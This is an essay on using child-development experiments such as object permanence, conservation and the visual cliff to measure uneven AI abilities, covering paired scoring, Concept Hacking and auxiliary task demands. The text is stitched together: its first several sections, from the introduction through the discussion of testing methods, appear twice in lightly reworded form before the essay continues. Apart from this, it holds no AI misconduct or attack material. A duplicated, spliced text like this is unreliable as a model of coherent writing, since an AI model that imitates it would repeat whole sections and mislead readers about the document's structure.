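# Using child development research to map uneven AI abilities

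## Uneven AI abilities and what child development research offers for measuring them

Artificial intelligence (AI) models have jagged profiles, meaning that their pattern of strengths and weaknesses across abilities differs markedly from the human pattern. Large AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, but The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) also reports failures on elementary-school problems. Researchers at Apple took simple word problems from a widely used test and added details that don't affect the answer. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and the added detail is that five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. The total is still 190. Every model they tested in 2025 did substantially worse on problems with such additions.

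Child development research studies how children come to perceive, count, reason and understand other people. Its researchers have spent decades finding ways to test what children know when they cannot explain it, have never been to school and will not sit through long instructions. Some AI researchers now borrow these experiments, mostly to test AI systems rather than to build them. The idea of using the child as a model for AI goes back to Alan Turing. The Association for Psychological Science's *Children, Creativity, and the Real Key to Intelligence* recounts his 1950 suggestion to build a machine that simulates a child's mind instead of an adult's.

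### Moravec's paradox and the word "jagged"

In a 1988 book, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that reasoning tasks people find hard are fairly easy to program, while seeing, grasping and moving about, which people do without effort, are very hard to program. This observation is called Moravec's paradox. Science News Explores' *Easy for you, tough for a robot* illustrates it with a computer that beats a chess grandmaster and a robot that knocks down a row of pawns while reaching for a knight. Moravec himself compared computers with children, writing that matching a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement was "difficult or impossible" for a computer.

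The tasks that AI systems do badly change over time. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) recalls that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, could handle complex language tasks after seeing a few examples but could not do simple arithmetic reliably. The olympiad medals came about five years later. Moravec's paradox therefore still shows that difficulty for people is a bad guide to difficulty for machines, but it is not much use for listing which tasks will be hard for machines.

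The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), a field experiment on knowledge workers who used AI. The frontier is the boundary between the tasks AI can do and the tasks it can't, and it is jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to the person doing them can fall on opposite sides. Since then, people have come to apply the word to the models themselves. They use it for unevenness between abilities, such as mathematics and vision, and for unevenness between near-identical versions of a single task, as with the kiwis. A profile describes unevenness between abilities, but unevenness between versions makes any profile harder to draw, because a score on one version may not carry over to the next.

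Unevenness has to be measured against a baseline. People as a group are also better at some tasks than others. Nearly everyone, for example, recognises a friend's face more easily than they multiply two six-digit numbers. Morris and colleagues therefore treat jaggedness as an anthropocentric concept, in which a model is jagged only insofar as its pattern of strengths and weaknesses departs from the typical human one. Their baseline is either a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts. Comparing a model with four-year-olds instead can produce a different profile from the same answers.

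### Three accounts of how abilities develop

If children's abilities arrived in random order, a child's age would tell a tester very little. They don't, but psychologists disagree about why.

Jean Piaget (1896–1980) held that children construct knowledge through their own actions and pass through four stages. In the sensorimotor stage, from birth to about two, infants think through their senses and movements. The preoperational stage follows, then the concrete operational stage from six or seven, then the formal operational stage from about twelve, when children can reason about abstract propositions. A textbook from Oklahoma State University describes the theory as a staircase, in which the order never varies, no child skips a step, and each stage transforms and incorporates the one before. Piaget traced the move into the concrete operational stage to one general change, the ability to operate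 systematically on mental representations. Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, explain that he took this change to support abilities as different as understanding quantity and taking another person's perspective. His theory therefore predicts that abilities in separate domains should arrive at roughly the same time, which matters more for machines than the fixed order of stages.

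According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers have largely discredited the strict version of the theory, with its distinct stages, because it greatly underestimates young children, overestimates how logical adolescents and adults are, and leaves out how much a child's thinking varies at any one time. Luo and colleagues defend a weaker claim, that children first learn simple abilities for dealing with the physical world and build more complex ones on top.

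Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard, proposes in her core knowledge hypothesis that infants begin with a few specialised systems. In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) counts at least six, for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry, and says they work automatically and unconsciously from birth and throughout life. If the hypothesis is right, basic abilities should appear very early and separately in each domain, and skills that combine systems should come later. For instance, Spelke (2000) proposed that children learn verbal counting by building on one system that tracks objects and another that represents approximate numbers.

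Some of the evidence for this comes from an experiment in which Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod with its middle hidden behind a block until the infants lost interest and looked away. They then removed the block to reveal, on alternate trials, one whole rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. Infants look longer at what they see as a change. When the rod had been stationary, they looked equally long at both, as if they had formed no view about the hidden part. When the visible ends had moved together, they treated the rod as a single connected object. Infant knowledge is itself patchy by adult standards. In another study that Spelke reviews, two objects of different shape and colour emerged in turn from behind a screen, and young infants were no more surprised to find one object there than two.

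Whether any of this is innate remains in dispute. A rival group of accounts holds that children build theories from evidence, much as scientists do, an idea that psychologists have nicknamed the "theory theory". Gopnik and Wellman (2012), in *Reconstructing constructivism*, allow that newborns may have innate theories, but insist that even those are open to revision, which is where they part company with core knowledge. They describe the revision with Bayes' rule:

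P(H | E) ∝ P(E | H) × P(H)

The probability of a hypothesis after seeing evidence is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. In an invented example, a child gives a probability of 0.1 to the idea that people act on what they believe, and 0.9 to the idea that people act on what is true. Seeing someone search in the wrong place is four times as likely under the first idea as under the second. The child's confidence in the first idea rises from 0.1 to 0.31 after one such event, 0.64 after two and 0.88 after three. Change is gradual, with intermediate steps, and its pace depends on the evidence the child sees. Gopnik and Wellman describe a shift in children's understanding of minds from emotion and action to intentions and simple perception, then to the difference between knowledge and ignorance, and only then to belief.

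These accounts of child development make different predictions when applied to machines. On Piaget's account, a deeply uneven profile is an anomaly. On Spelke's, a system could be strong in one domain and have no ability in another. If theories come from evidence, the profile should depend heavily on the training data. Luo and colleagues side with core knowledge and argue that language models handle complex tasks unreliably because they never acquired the simple abilities those tasks build on. Their evidence included GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that is now several generations old. It came near human level at understanding intentions, which they say children develop at six or seven, but failed a perspective-taking task that children master at around three. They acknowledge that their argument depends on human and machine cognition sharing some basic structure. Otherwise, a model could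 reach the complex ability by another route and never need the simple one. It is safer to use the order in which children acquire abilities to measure a model than to predict what it will learn next.

### Typical ages and the methods behind them

The ages on such a ruler belong to particular experiments. The table gives four abilities that have been important in this research.

| Ability | Usual age | Method behind that age | What other methods suggest |
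|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence: knowing that a hidden object still exists | By about 5 months | Looking time: infants look longer when a hidden object seems to have vanished | About 9 months, if the infant has to search for the object |
| Counting out a requested number | "One" at 24 to 30 months, larger numbers later | An adult asks for a number of toys and checks how many the child hands over | Infants already respond to approximate number in looking-time studies |
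| False belief: predicting what a mistaken person will do | About 4 years | The child answers a question about where the person will look | Possibly infancy, by looking measures, though psychologists dispute this |
| Conservation of quantity: knowing that rearranging things does not change how many there are | 6 to 7 years | The child compares two equal rows of tokens before and after an adult spreads one out | Younger children do better if the change seems accidental |

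Piaget concluded that infants acquire object permanence at about nine months, because younger infants do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth. Later psychologists measured looking instead of searching and found signs of the same knowledge months earlier. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a keynote at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, uses this disagreement to explain the difference between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is showing it on a particular test. A five-month-old might know that the toy is there but forget to search for it or fail to coordinate the movements needed to get it.

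Conservation has a similar history. In the standard procedure, described in *Evidence for an inhibitory-control theory of the reasoning brain*, a child agrees that two rows hold the same number of tokens, and the experimenter then spreads one row out. Children under six or seven tend to say that the longer row now has more. Piaget read this as illogical thinking. But *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* recounts that more children answered correctly when McGarrigle and Donaldson had a "naughty teddy bear" disturb the row, as if to spoil the game. The tokens and the question were the same, but the apparent point of the exercise had changed. An adult who deliberately rearranges a row and then asks about it again may seem to be hinting that something important has happened.

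Tests can also overestimate a child's ability. A test of reciting number words would do so for many children, who can say the words before they understand them as quantities. *How to grow a self* summarises the psychologist Susan Carey's account, in which most children under two do not seem to grasp number at all and begin to understand "one" some months later. A statement like "models count at the level of a three-year-old" is therefore meaningful only if it specifies which counting test the three-year-old took.

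Both errors occur with AI. A 2024 study by Hu and Frank, which Mitchell cites, found that the probabilities several fairly small language models assigned to sentences showed a grasp of grammar, but the models did poorly when asked to judge whether sentences were grammatical. The extra demands of the judging task hid the ability. Mitchell's group found the reverse in 2025, using grid puzzles built around simple concepts such as inside and outside. When OpenAI's o3 and two other leading reasoning models produced the correct grid, they also stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the models' correct answers came from a wrong or unintended rule, which accuracy scores alone would not have shown.

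### What the experiments offer AI testing

The first advantage of these tasks is that they need no schooling. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) points out that researchers usually test language models on material that requires broad world knowledge, mature language and the ability to follow long instructions. A failure could come from lacking any of these. Eleanor Gibson's "visual cliff" requires almost none of them. Gibson placed crawling infants on a platform between a shallow drop and an apparently deep one, both safely covered by clear glass. The infants refused to cross the deep side even when a parent called from it. Rats reared in the dark also avoided the deep side when first exposed to light.

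The visual cliff is also a non-verbal measure, since the infant responds by crawling. *BabyVision* (2026), a set of visual tasks that young children can solve, takes the same approach with AI. It keeps verbal demands low and includes a version in which models answer by producing an image, on the grounds that children can trace paths and complete patterns by drawing before they can explain a solution in words. It also compares models directly with children at different stages of development. Unlike a pass mark, grading by age shows how far a model falls short. Developmental psychologists also routinely add matched controls, which are versions of a task that differ only in the feature under study.

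Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call on researchers to stop using human tests on AI and to develop principled tests specifically for it. Their objection has merit, and it also applies to tasks designed for children. The Yale Review notes that human tests rely on the unstated assumption that nobody taking them has memorised large parts of the internet. Psychologists have written about the classic false-belief stories for decades, so a language model, unlike an infant, may well have been trained on the answers. But I think this is a much stronger objection to copying the tasks than to borrowing the methods. Mitchell's case rests on the habit of looking for other explanations of a success, which is just as useful in designing a test for AI alone.

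## Uneven AI abilities and what child development research offers for measuring them

Artificial intelligence (AI) models have jagged profiles, meaning that their pattern of strengths and weaknesses across abilities differs markedly from the human pattern. Large AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, yet The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) also reports failures on elementary-school problems. Researchers at Apple took simple word problems from a widely used test and added details that don't affect the answer. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. He has 190 kiwis regardless of their size. Every model the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse on problems with such additions.

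Child development research is the study of how children come to perceive, count, reason and understand other people. Psychologists in this field have spent decades finding ways to test what young children know, even when the children can't explain it, have never been to school and won't sit through long instructions. Some AI researchers now borrow their experiments. The idea of using the child as a model for AI goes back to Alan Turing. The Association for Psychological Science's *Children, Creativity, and the Real Key to Intelligence* recounts that in 1950 he suggested programming a machine to simulate a child's mind instead of an adult's. The newer work is mostly about testing machines rather than building them, which was Turing's concern.

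### Moravec's paradox and the word "jagged"

In a 1988 book, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that reasoning tasks people find hard are fairly easy to program, while seeing, grasping and moving about, which people do without effort, are very hard. Science News Explores' *Easy for you, tough for a robot* illustrates this observation, known as Moravec's paradox, with a computer that beats a chess grandmaster and a robot that knocks down a row of pawns while reaching for a knight. Moravec himself compared computers with children, writing that matching a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement was "difficult or impossible" for a computer.

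AI's weak spots change over time. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could handle complex language tasks after seeing a few examples but could not do simple arithmetic reliably (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*). The olympiad medals came about five years later. The lasting point of Moravec's paradox is that difficulty for people is a bad guide to difficulty for machines, but because the weak spots change, the paradox is not much use as a list of tasks that will be hard for machines.

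The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), a field experiment on knowledge workers who used AI. The frontier is the boundary between the tasks AI can do and the tasks it can't, and it is jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to the person doing them can fall on opposite sides. People now apply the word to the models themselves, to describe both unevenness between abilities, such as mathematics and vision, and unevenness between near-identical versions of a single task, as with the kiwis. A profile describes the first kind of unevenness, but the second makes any profile harder to draw because a score on one version may not carry over to the next.

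Unevenness has to be measured against a baseline. No person is equally good at everything, and people as a group have peaks and valleys too. For example, nearly everyone recognises a friend's face more easily than they multiply two six-digit numbers. Morris and colleagues therefore treat jaggedness as an anthropocentric concept. They count a model as smooth if it has the same peaks and valleys as people, and as jagged only insofar as its pattern departs from the typical human one. Their baseline is either a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts. Comparing the model with four-year-olds instead can produce a different profile from the same answers.

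### Three accounts of how abilities develop

If children's abilities arrived in random order, a child's age would tell a tester very little. They don't, but psychologists disagree about why.

Jean Piaget (1896–1980) held that children construct knowledge through their own actions and pass through four stages. In the sensorimotor stage, from birth to about two, infants think through their senses and movements. The preoperational stage follows, then the concrete operational stage from six or seven, then the formal operational stage from about twelve, when children can reason about abstract propositions. A textbook from Oklahoma State University compares the stages to a staircase: the order never varies, no child skips a step, and each stage transforms and incorporates the one before. Piaget traced the move into the concrete operational stage to one general change, the ability to carry out systematic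 operations on mental representations. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child* (Luo, Li and Deng, 2025) explains that he thought this change supported abilities as different as understanding quantity and taking another person's perspective. The theory therefore implies that abilities in separate domains should arrive at roughly the same time, which matters more for machines than the fixed order of the stages.

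According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the evidence has largely discredited distinct stages, and the theory greatly underestimates young children, overestimates the logic of adolescents and adults, and leaves out how much a child's thinking varies at any one time. Luo and colleagues argue that a weaker claim still holds, that children first learn simple abilities for dealing with the physical world and build more complex ones on top.

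The core knowledge hypothesis of Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard, is that infants begin with a few specialised systems. In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) counts at least six, for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry, and says they work automatically and unconsciously from birth and throughout life. On this account, basic abilities appear very early and separately in each domain, while skills that combine systems come later. For instance, Spelke (2000) asked how children might learn verbal counting by building on one system that tracks objects and another that represents approximate numbers.

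For example, Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod with its middle hidden behind a block. Once the infants' interest declined, the experimenters removed the block to reveal, on alternate trials, one whole rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. Infants tend to look longer at what strikes them as a change. If the rod had been stationary, their looking time rose equally for both outcomes, as if they had formed no view about the hidden part. But if the visible ends had moved together, the infants treated the rod as a single connected object. Infant knowledge is also patchy by adult standards. In another study that Spelke reviews, two objects of different shape and colour emerged alternately from behind a screen, and infants were no more surprised to find one object there than two.

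Whether any of this is innate remains in dispute. A rival group of accounts holds that children build theories from evidence, much as scientists do, an idea that goes by the name of the "theory theory". Gopnik and Wellman (2012), in *Reconstructing constructivism*, allow that newborns may have innate theories, but insist that even those are open to revision, which is where they part company with core knowledge. They describe the revision with Bayes' rule:

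P(H | E) ∝ P(E | H) × P(H)

The probability of a hypothesis after seeing evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand times the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. In an invented example, a child gives a probability of 0.1 to the idea that people act on what they believe, and 0.9 to the idea that they act on what is true. Seeing someone search in the wrong place is four times as likely under the first idea as under the second. The child's confidence in the first idea rises to 0.31 after one such event, 0.64 after two and 0.88 after three. Change is gradual, with intermediate steps, and its pace depends on the evidence the child sees. Gopnik and Wellman describe children's understanding of minds as shifting from emotion and action to intentions and simple perception, then to the difference between knowledge and ignorance, and finally to minds as representing the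 world, rightly or wrongly.

Psychologists devised these accounts for children, and they make different predictions about machines. A deeply uneven profile is an anomaly on Piaget's account, while on Spelke's a system could be strong in one domain and have no ability in another. If learners build theories from evidence, a model's profile should depend heavily on its training data. Luo and colleagues favor the core knowledge account and argue that language models handle complex tasks unreliably because they never acquired the simple abilities those tasks depend on. Their evidence included GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that is now several generations old. It came near human level at understanding intentions, an ability they date to six or seven years at the earliest, but failed a perspective-taking task that children can master at three. They acknowledge that their argument depends on human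 and machine cognition sharing some basic structure. Without that shared structure, a model could acquire a complex ability in another way, without needing the simple one. It is therefore safer to use the order in which children acquire abilities to measure a model than to predict what it will learn next.

### Typical ages and the methods behind them

The ages on such a ruler belong to particular experiments. Four abilities illustrate this.

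| Ability | Usual age | Method behind that age | What other methods suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence: knowing that a hidden object still exists | By about 5 months | Looking time: infants look longer at an event that the hidden object should have prevented | About 9 months, if the infant has to search for the object |
| Counting out a requested number | "One" at 24 to 30 months, larger numbers later | An adult asks for a number of toys and checks how many the child hands over | Infants already respond to approximate number in looking-time studies |
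| False belief: predicting what a mistaken person will do | About 4 years | The child answers a question about where the person will look | Possibly infancy, by looking measures, though psychologists dispute this |
| Conservation of quantity: knowing that rearranging things does not change how many there are | 6 to 7 years | The child compares two equal rows of tokens before and after an adult spreads one out | Younger children do better if the change seems accidental |

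The clearest case is object permanence, which Piaget put at about nine months because younger infants do not search for a toy under a cloth. Later psychologists measured looking instead and found signs of the same knowledge in infants months younger. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a keynote at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, uses this disagreement to explain the difference between competence and performance. Competence is having an ability, and performance is showing it on a particular test. A five-month-old might know that the toy is there but forget to search for it or fail to coordinate the movements needed to get it.

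Conservation has a similar history. *Evidence for an inhibitory-control theory of the reasoning brain* describes the standard procedure: the child agrees that two rows hold the same number of tokens, the experimenter spreads one row out, and children under six or seven tend to say that the longer row has more. Piaget read this as illogical thinking. But *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* recounts that when McGarrigle and Donaldson had a "naughty teddy bear" disturb the row, as if to spoil the game, more children gave the right answer. The task had the same structure, but its apparent purpose had changed. An adult who deliberately rearranges a row and then asks about it again may seem to be hinting that something important has happened.

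Many children can recite number words before they understand them as quantities, so a counting test that only asks them to recite would overstate their understanding. *How to grow a self* summarises the psychologist Susan Carey's account, in which most children under two do not seem to grasp the concept of number at all and begin to understand "one" some months later. Saying that a model "counts at the level of a three-year-old" is therefore meaningless unless we know which counting test the three-year-old took.

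Testers can make both mistakes with AI. In a 2024 study that Mitchell cites, Hu and Frank found that the probabilities several fairly small language models assigned to sentences showed a grasp of grammar, but the models did poorly when asked explicitly to judge whether sentences were grammatical. The extra demands of that task hid the ability. Mitchell's own group found the reverse with grid puzzles, each about a simple concept such as inside and outside. When OpenAI's o3 and two other leading reasoning models of 2025 produced the correct grid, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The models' other correct answers came with a wrong or unintended rule, which an accuracy score alone would not have shown.

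### What the experiments offer AI testing

Tasks for infants and young children need no schooling. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) points out that researchers typically test language models on material that requires broad world knowledge, mature language and the ability to follow long instructions, so a failure could come from lacking any of these. Eleanor Gibson's "visual cliff" requires almost none of them. Gibson placed crawling infants on a platform between a shallow drop and an apparently deep one, both covered by clear glass for safety. The infants typically refused to cross the deep side, even when a parent called them. Rats reared in the dark avoided the deep side the first time they were exposed to light.

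The visual cliff is also a non-verbal measure, since the infant responds by crawling. *BabyVision* (2026), which tests AI on visual tasks that young children can solve, likewise keeps verbal demands low. It includes a version in which models answer by producing an image, on the grounds that children trace paths and complete patterns by drawing before they can put a solution into words. It also compares models directly with children at different stages of development, which shows how far a model falls short rather than only whether it passes. Developmental psychologists also routinely add matched controls, which are versions of a task that differ only in the feature under study.

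Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call on researchers to stop giving AI tests made for people and to develop principled tests specifically for AI. They have a point, and it applies to children's tasks too. The Yale Review notes that human tests rest on an unstated assumption that nobody taking them has memorised large parts of the internet. Psychologists have written about the classic false-belief stories for decades, so the answers may well be in a language model's training data. But this is a much stronger objection to copying the tasks than to borrowing the methods. Mitchell recommends developmental research largely because its researchers look for other explanations of a success, and anyone designing a test specifically for AI would need to do the same.

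Results like these bear on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, though people define it in conflicting ways. A single-threshold definition counts a system as generally intelligent once it reaches a set score on one scale. Suppose the scale is an average over ten abilities and the required score is 100, the typical adult score. A system that scores 100 on everything qualifies. So does one that scores 190 on five abilities and 10 on the other five, though few people would call it general. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead proposes a profile of cognitive abilities, compared with people's.

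Drawing such a profile takes several steps, and a mistake in an early step undermines the later ones. Investigators first have to adapt an experiment with children into a fair test for a model. They then run it in three domains (physical objects, number and other people's minds) and compare the model's scores with children's. Where a model does badly, they need to find out whether it lacks the ability or the test kept it from showing the ability. They can then compute the profile, and perhaps a jaggedness index, a single number for the spread of a model's scores relative to human performance. Finally, they decide what conclusions the profile supports about general intelligence, forecasts and safety rules.

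## Turning an experiment with children into a fair test for an AI model

An AI model has no gaze to watch and no hands to search with, so researchers have to replace parts of an experiment designed for children, and each replacement can make the result misleading. The model may pass without having the ability being tested, because it memorised the answer or found a shortcut, meaning some other cue to the right answer. It may also fail despite having the ability, for instance because the images are too small to make out. Conservation of number, the task with two rows of tokens, is a good example.

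### What to keep and how the model should answer

A tester first has to identify which contrast made the original experiment informative. Firestone (2020) points out in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that poor motor control would explain why babies drop their toys just as well as ignorance of gravity would. Psychologists avoided this problem by showing infants some objects resting on a support and others floating without one, and the infants looked longer at the floating ones. A version for an AI model has to keep the contrast between supported and unsupported objects, but it can drop the puppet stage and the measure of looking time. In the conservation task, the contrast is between changing the number of tokens and changing only their arrangement. The standard procedure changes only the arrangement, so a tester has to add trials that change the number.

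The tester also has to choose how the model will respond. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a tester can compare the probabilities of two answers without asking the model to say anything. *BabyReasoningBench* does this with 19 classic child experiments rewritten as multiple-choice text. It adds up the log probabilities of the words in each answer and takes the highest total as the model's choice. Every extra word lowers the total, so the answers need to be similar in length. Many commercial models don't provide probabilities, so testers have to ask them to choose between labelled options instead. Other tasks suit an action, such as filling in a grid, or a drawing, as in BabyVision.

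Changing the format of a task can change which ability it tests. *BabyReasoningBench* acknowledges that some of its tasks, including one where children work out which blocks set off a machine, may work better with pictures. If a tester describes a visual scene in words, the task no longer tests vision. If a visual problem requires a verbal answer, a model may find the solution but fail to describe it.

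### Matched pairs whose answers reverse

For the conservation task, a matched control would be a second video in which the adult spreads the row and also adds a token. The question for both videos is whether the rows still have the same number of tokens. The right answer is yes for the first video and no for the second.

*Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) describes a careful test of this kind for video with sound. The two clips in each pair differ in one feature, such as whether a drum is struck two or three times, and the designers made that difference as easy to see and hear as they could. The model is given a sound and picks the silent video that matches it, or the reverse. Swapping the soundtracks within a pair also produces two impossible clips, each wrong in exactly one respect. The designers balanced how often each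 answer letter is correct, so a model gains nothing by favouring "A".

Because the two versions have opposite correct answers, researchers can score them as a pair and give credit only if the model gets both right. The table shows how four kinds of model score on the conservation videos.

| How the model answers | Row spread out (correct: yes) | Row spread out, token added (correct: no) | Score by item | Score by pair |
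|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps track of number | Yes | No | 100% | 100% |
| Repeats the textbook answer, "still the same" | Yes | Yes | 50% | 0% |
| Judges by the length of the row | No | No | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | Either | Either | 50% | 25% |

Scoring by item cannot separate the last three. A model with item accuracy *a* on such pairs has a pair accuracy between 2*a* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and *a*, so an item score of 75% is compatible with any pair score from 50% to 75%. But pair scoring is strict about mistakes unrelated to the ability. A model that has the ability but makes such a mistake on one item in ten will score only 81% by pair.

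Scores can be much lower by pair than by scene. *PhysMind* (2026) presents a system that turns video into a runnable simulation, and compares it with other models on pairs of scenes. The objects in each pair start from the same positions, but a hidden property such as friction differs, so they touch in only one of the scenes. The system answered correctly for 59.64% of scenes, but got both scenes right in only 27.09% of pairs. If both figures cover the same scenes, it gave the same answer to both scenes in about 65% of pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got both right in about 22% of pairs, slightly below random guessing.

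Minimal Video Pairs, a test of 55,000 questions about near-identical videos, also scores by pair. According to *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), the best model at the time scored 40.2%, compared with 92.9% for people and 25% for guessing. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) describes a stricter rule from another physics test, IntPhys 2, in which the model rates how plausible each clip is. The model gets credit for a scene only if it rates every possible clip above every impossible one. With two possible and two impossible clips, random ratings would succeed one time in six.

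### Concept Hacking

In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied reversed pairs to multimodal models, which take images or video as well as text, and called the method Concept Hacking. They took 45 questions from CoreCognition, their own test of 12 abilities that children develop, and altered the picture so that the same question had the opposite answer. They kept irrelevant details, such as the viewing angle and textures, the same. One original picture shows a bridge of constant width running out to sea, and the model has to recognise that the bridge only appears to narrow. In the altered picture, the bridge actually narrows.

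Li and colleagues class the answers to each pair as follows:

- **Right on both versions:** the model has the core knowledge.
- **Right on the original only:** the model used a shortcut, probably learned from similar pictures in its training data.
- **Wrong on the original:** the model lacks the knowledge, whatever it answers for the altered picture. A model that takes distant objects to be physically thinner will be right about the tapering bridge by accident.

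Li and colleagues then plotted each model's accuracy on the original pictures against its accuracy on the altered ones. One group of models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered versions. GPT-4o's answer about the tapering bridge was that converging lines create an illusion of decreasing width. Another group had the reverse pattern, which they read as missing knowledge. Most models scored above chance on both sets but below people, and almost none did about equally well on the two, as people did.

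The wider study covered 230 models, of which 25 were proprietary. The rest were open and had between 1 billion and 110 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models included GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, all now several generations old.

Li and colleagues conclude that as models grow they rely more on shortcuts, or keep their deficits, instead of moving towards understanding. I think their results show only that size did not fix the problem in these models, not that it made the problem worse. They report no straightforward relation between a model's size and its vulnerability to the altered pictures. Many of the models that relied on shortcuts were small and weak, and a few were among the largest and best. Forty-five pairs is also a small sample. A model whose true accuracy was 50% would score anywhere from about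 35% to 65% on 19 out of 20 such sets. Some failures may also be failures of perception, since a model has to detect the taper before it can reason about it.

The basic finding has held up with a much simpler question. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes a test in which models saw pictures of well-known animals, some with an extra leg, and had to say whether each was an animal with four legs. Every model was right about all the ordinary animals, but average accuracy on the altered ones was 25.11%. Weighting the two kinds of picture equally gives an average of about 63%, which hides that the models mostly answered "yes" whether or not the animal had an extra leg.

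### Removing demands that have nothing to do with the ability

An auxiliary task demand is anything a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024) distinguish it from difficulty in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but it's still a test of arithmetic. Putting the sums into a story adds an auxiliary demand, because the test then also requires reading.

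Hu and Frank gave 13 open language models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, pairs of tests that differed mainly in these demands. In one comparison, the models either had to write an answer or only had to give the correct answer a higher probability than the alternatives. A typical problem asks how much a coat costs if a chair and the coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The answer is $1.50, though $3 comes to mind first. The other comparison was between asking the model a question and reading off its probabilities, and it included the grammar test described earlier.

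The more demanding version generally produced lower scores, and the gap tended to be wider for smaller models. The link with size was statistically significant in three of the four areas Hu and Frank tested, but not for trick problems like the one about the coat. They also tested one model at ten points during its training, and the less demanding method revealed abilities earlier. So the size or stage at which a model seems to acquire an ability depends partly on the test, just as the age at which infants show object permanence depends on whether they have to search or only look. But choosing an answer is not always easier than writing one. Hu and Frank cite a study in which models did better at producing answers, possibly because its wrong options were deliberately tempting.

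The gap shrank with size, but leading models still had it in 2025. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave three reasoning models the same 480 grid puzzles as text and as images. OpenAI's o3, at medium effort and without tools, solved 77.1% from text and 5.6% from images. People, who saw images, solved 73.0%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar drops. Letting o3 write and run code raised its image score to 29.2%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, yet a substantial share of the rules they wrote down captured the intended idea. Judged by the image scores alone, the models would have seemed barely able to reason abstractly.

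The text version had the opposite fault. It represented each colour by a number from 0 to 9, which gave the models a cue that people didn't have. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the rarest numbers, sorted them and returned the second smallest, which happened to be correct. Changing the format to remove a demand can therefore add a shortcut, and testers need to check for both.

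Firestone offers three ways to make such comparisons fair, each drawn from a case in which researchers had to rethink an apparent difference:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Tiny changes to a picture can make a vision system call a cat a dog while people see no change. But when researchers required the changes to fool systems that viewed pictures through a model of the human retina, the altered cats began to look like dogs to people too, at least at a glance.
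- **Give people the machine's limits.** Some systems label patches of visual noise "crossword puzzle", but they have to pick from a fixed list. People who had to pick from the same kind of list agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict.
- **Give each a task that suits it.** People recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Machines seemed to decline gradually, but the experimenters had chosen the patches by testing people. With patches chosen by testing machines, the machines' accuracy collapsed as well.

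Sometimes a gap remains even after all this. Firestone's example is a 2018 study of nine image-recognition networks trained to judge whether two shapes were the same. All nine stayed at or near chance. On one problem that people learned from six examples, the best network was not significantly above chance after a million examples. The pictures were simple and there were only two possible answers, so Firestone could find no incidental demand that would explain the failure. These networks were of an older kind, but a failure is still better evidence of a missing ability once the tester has ruled out simpler explanations.

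### Varying the prompt, and reading the answer correctly

In *LEVANTE-bench*, Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) measured how much the wording of a test affects models' scores before they compared models with children. They ran five small models on six tasks, with eight prompts for each task. The prompts combined four ways of framing the task with two answer formats, a single letter or a structured format called JSON. The answer format made little difference, with average accuracy at 46.9% for letters and 45.7% for JSON.

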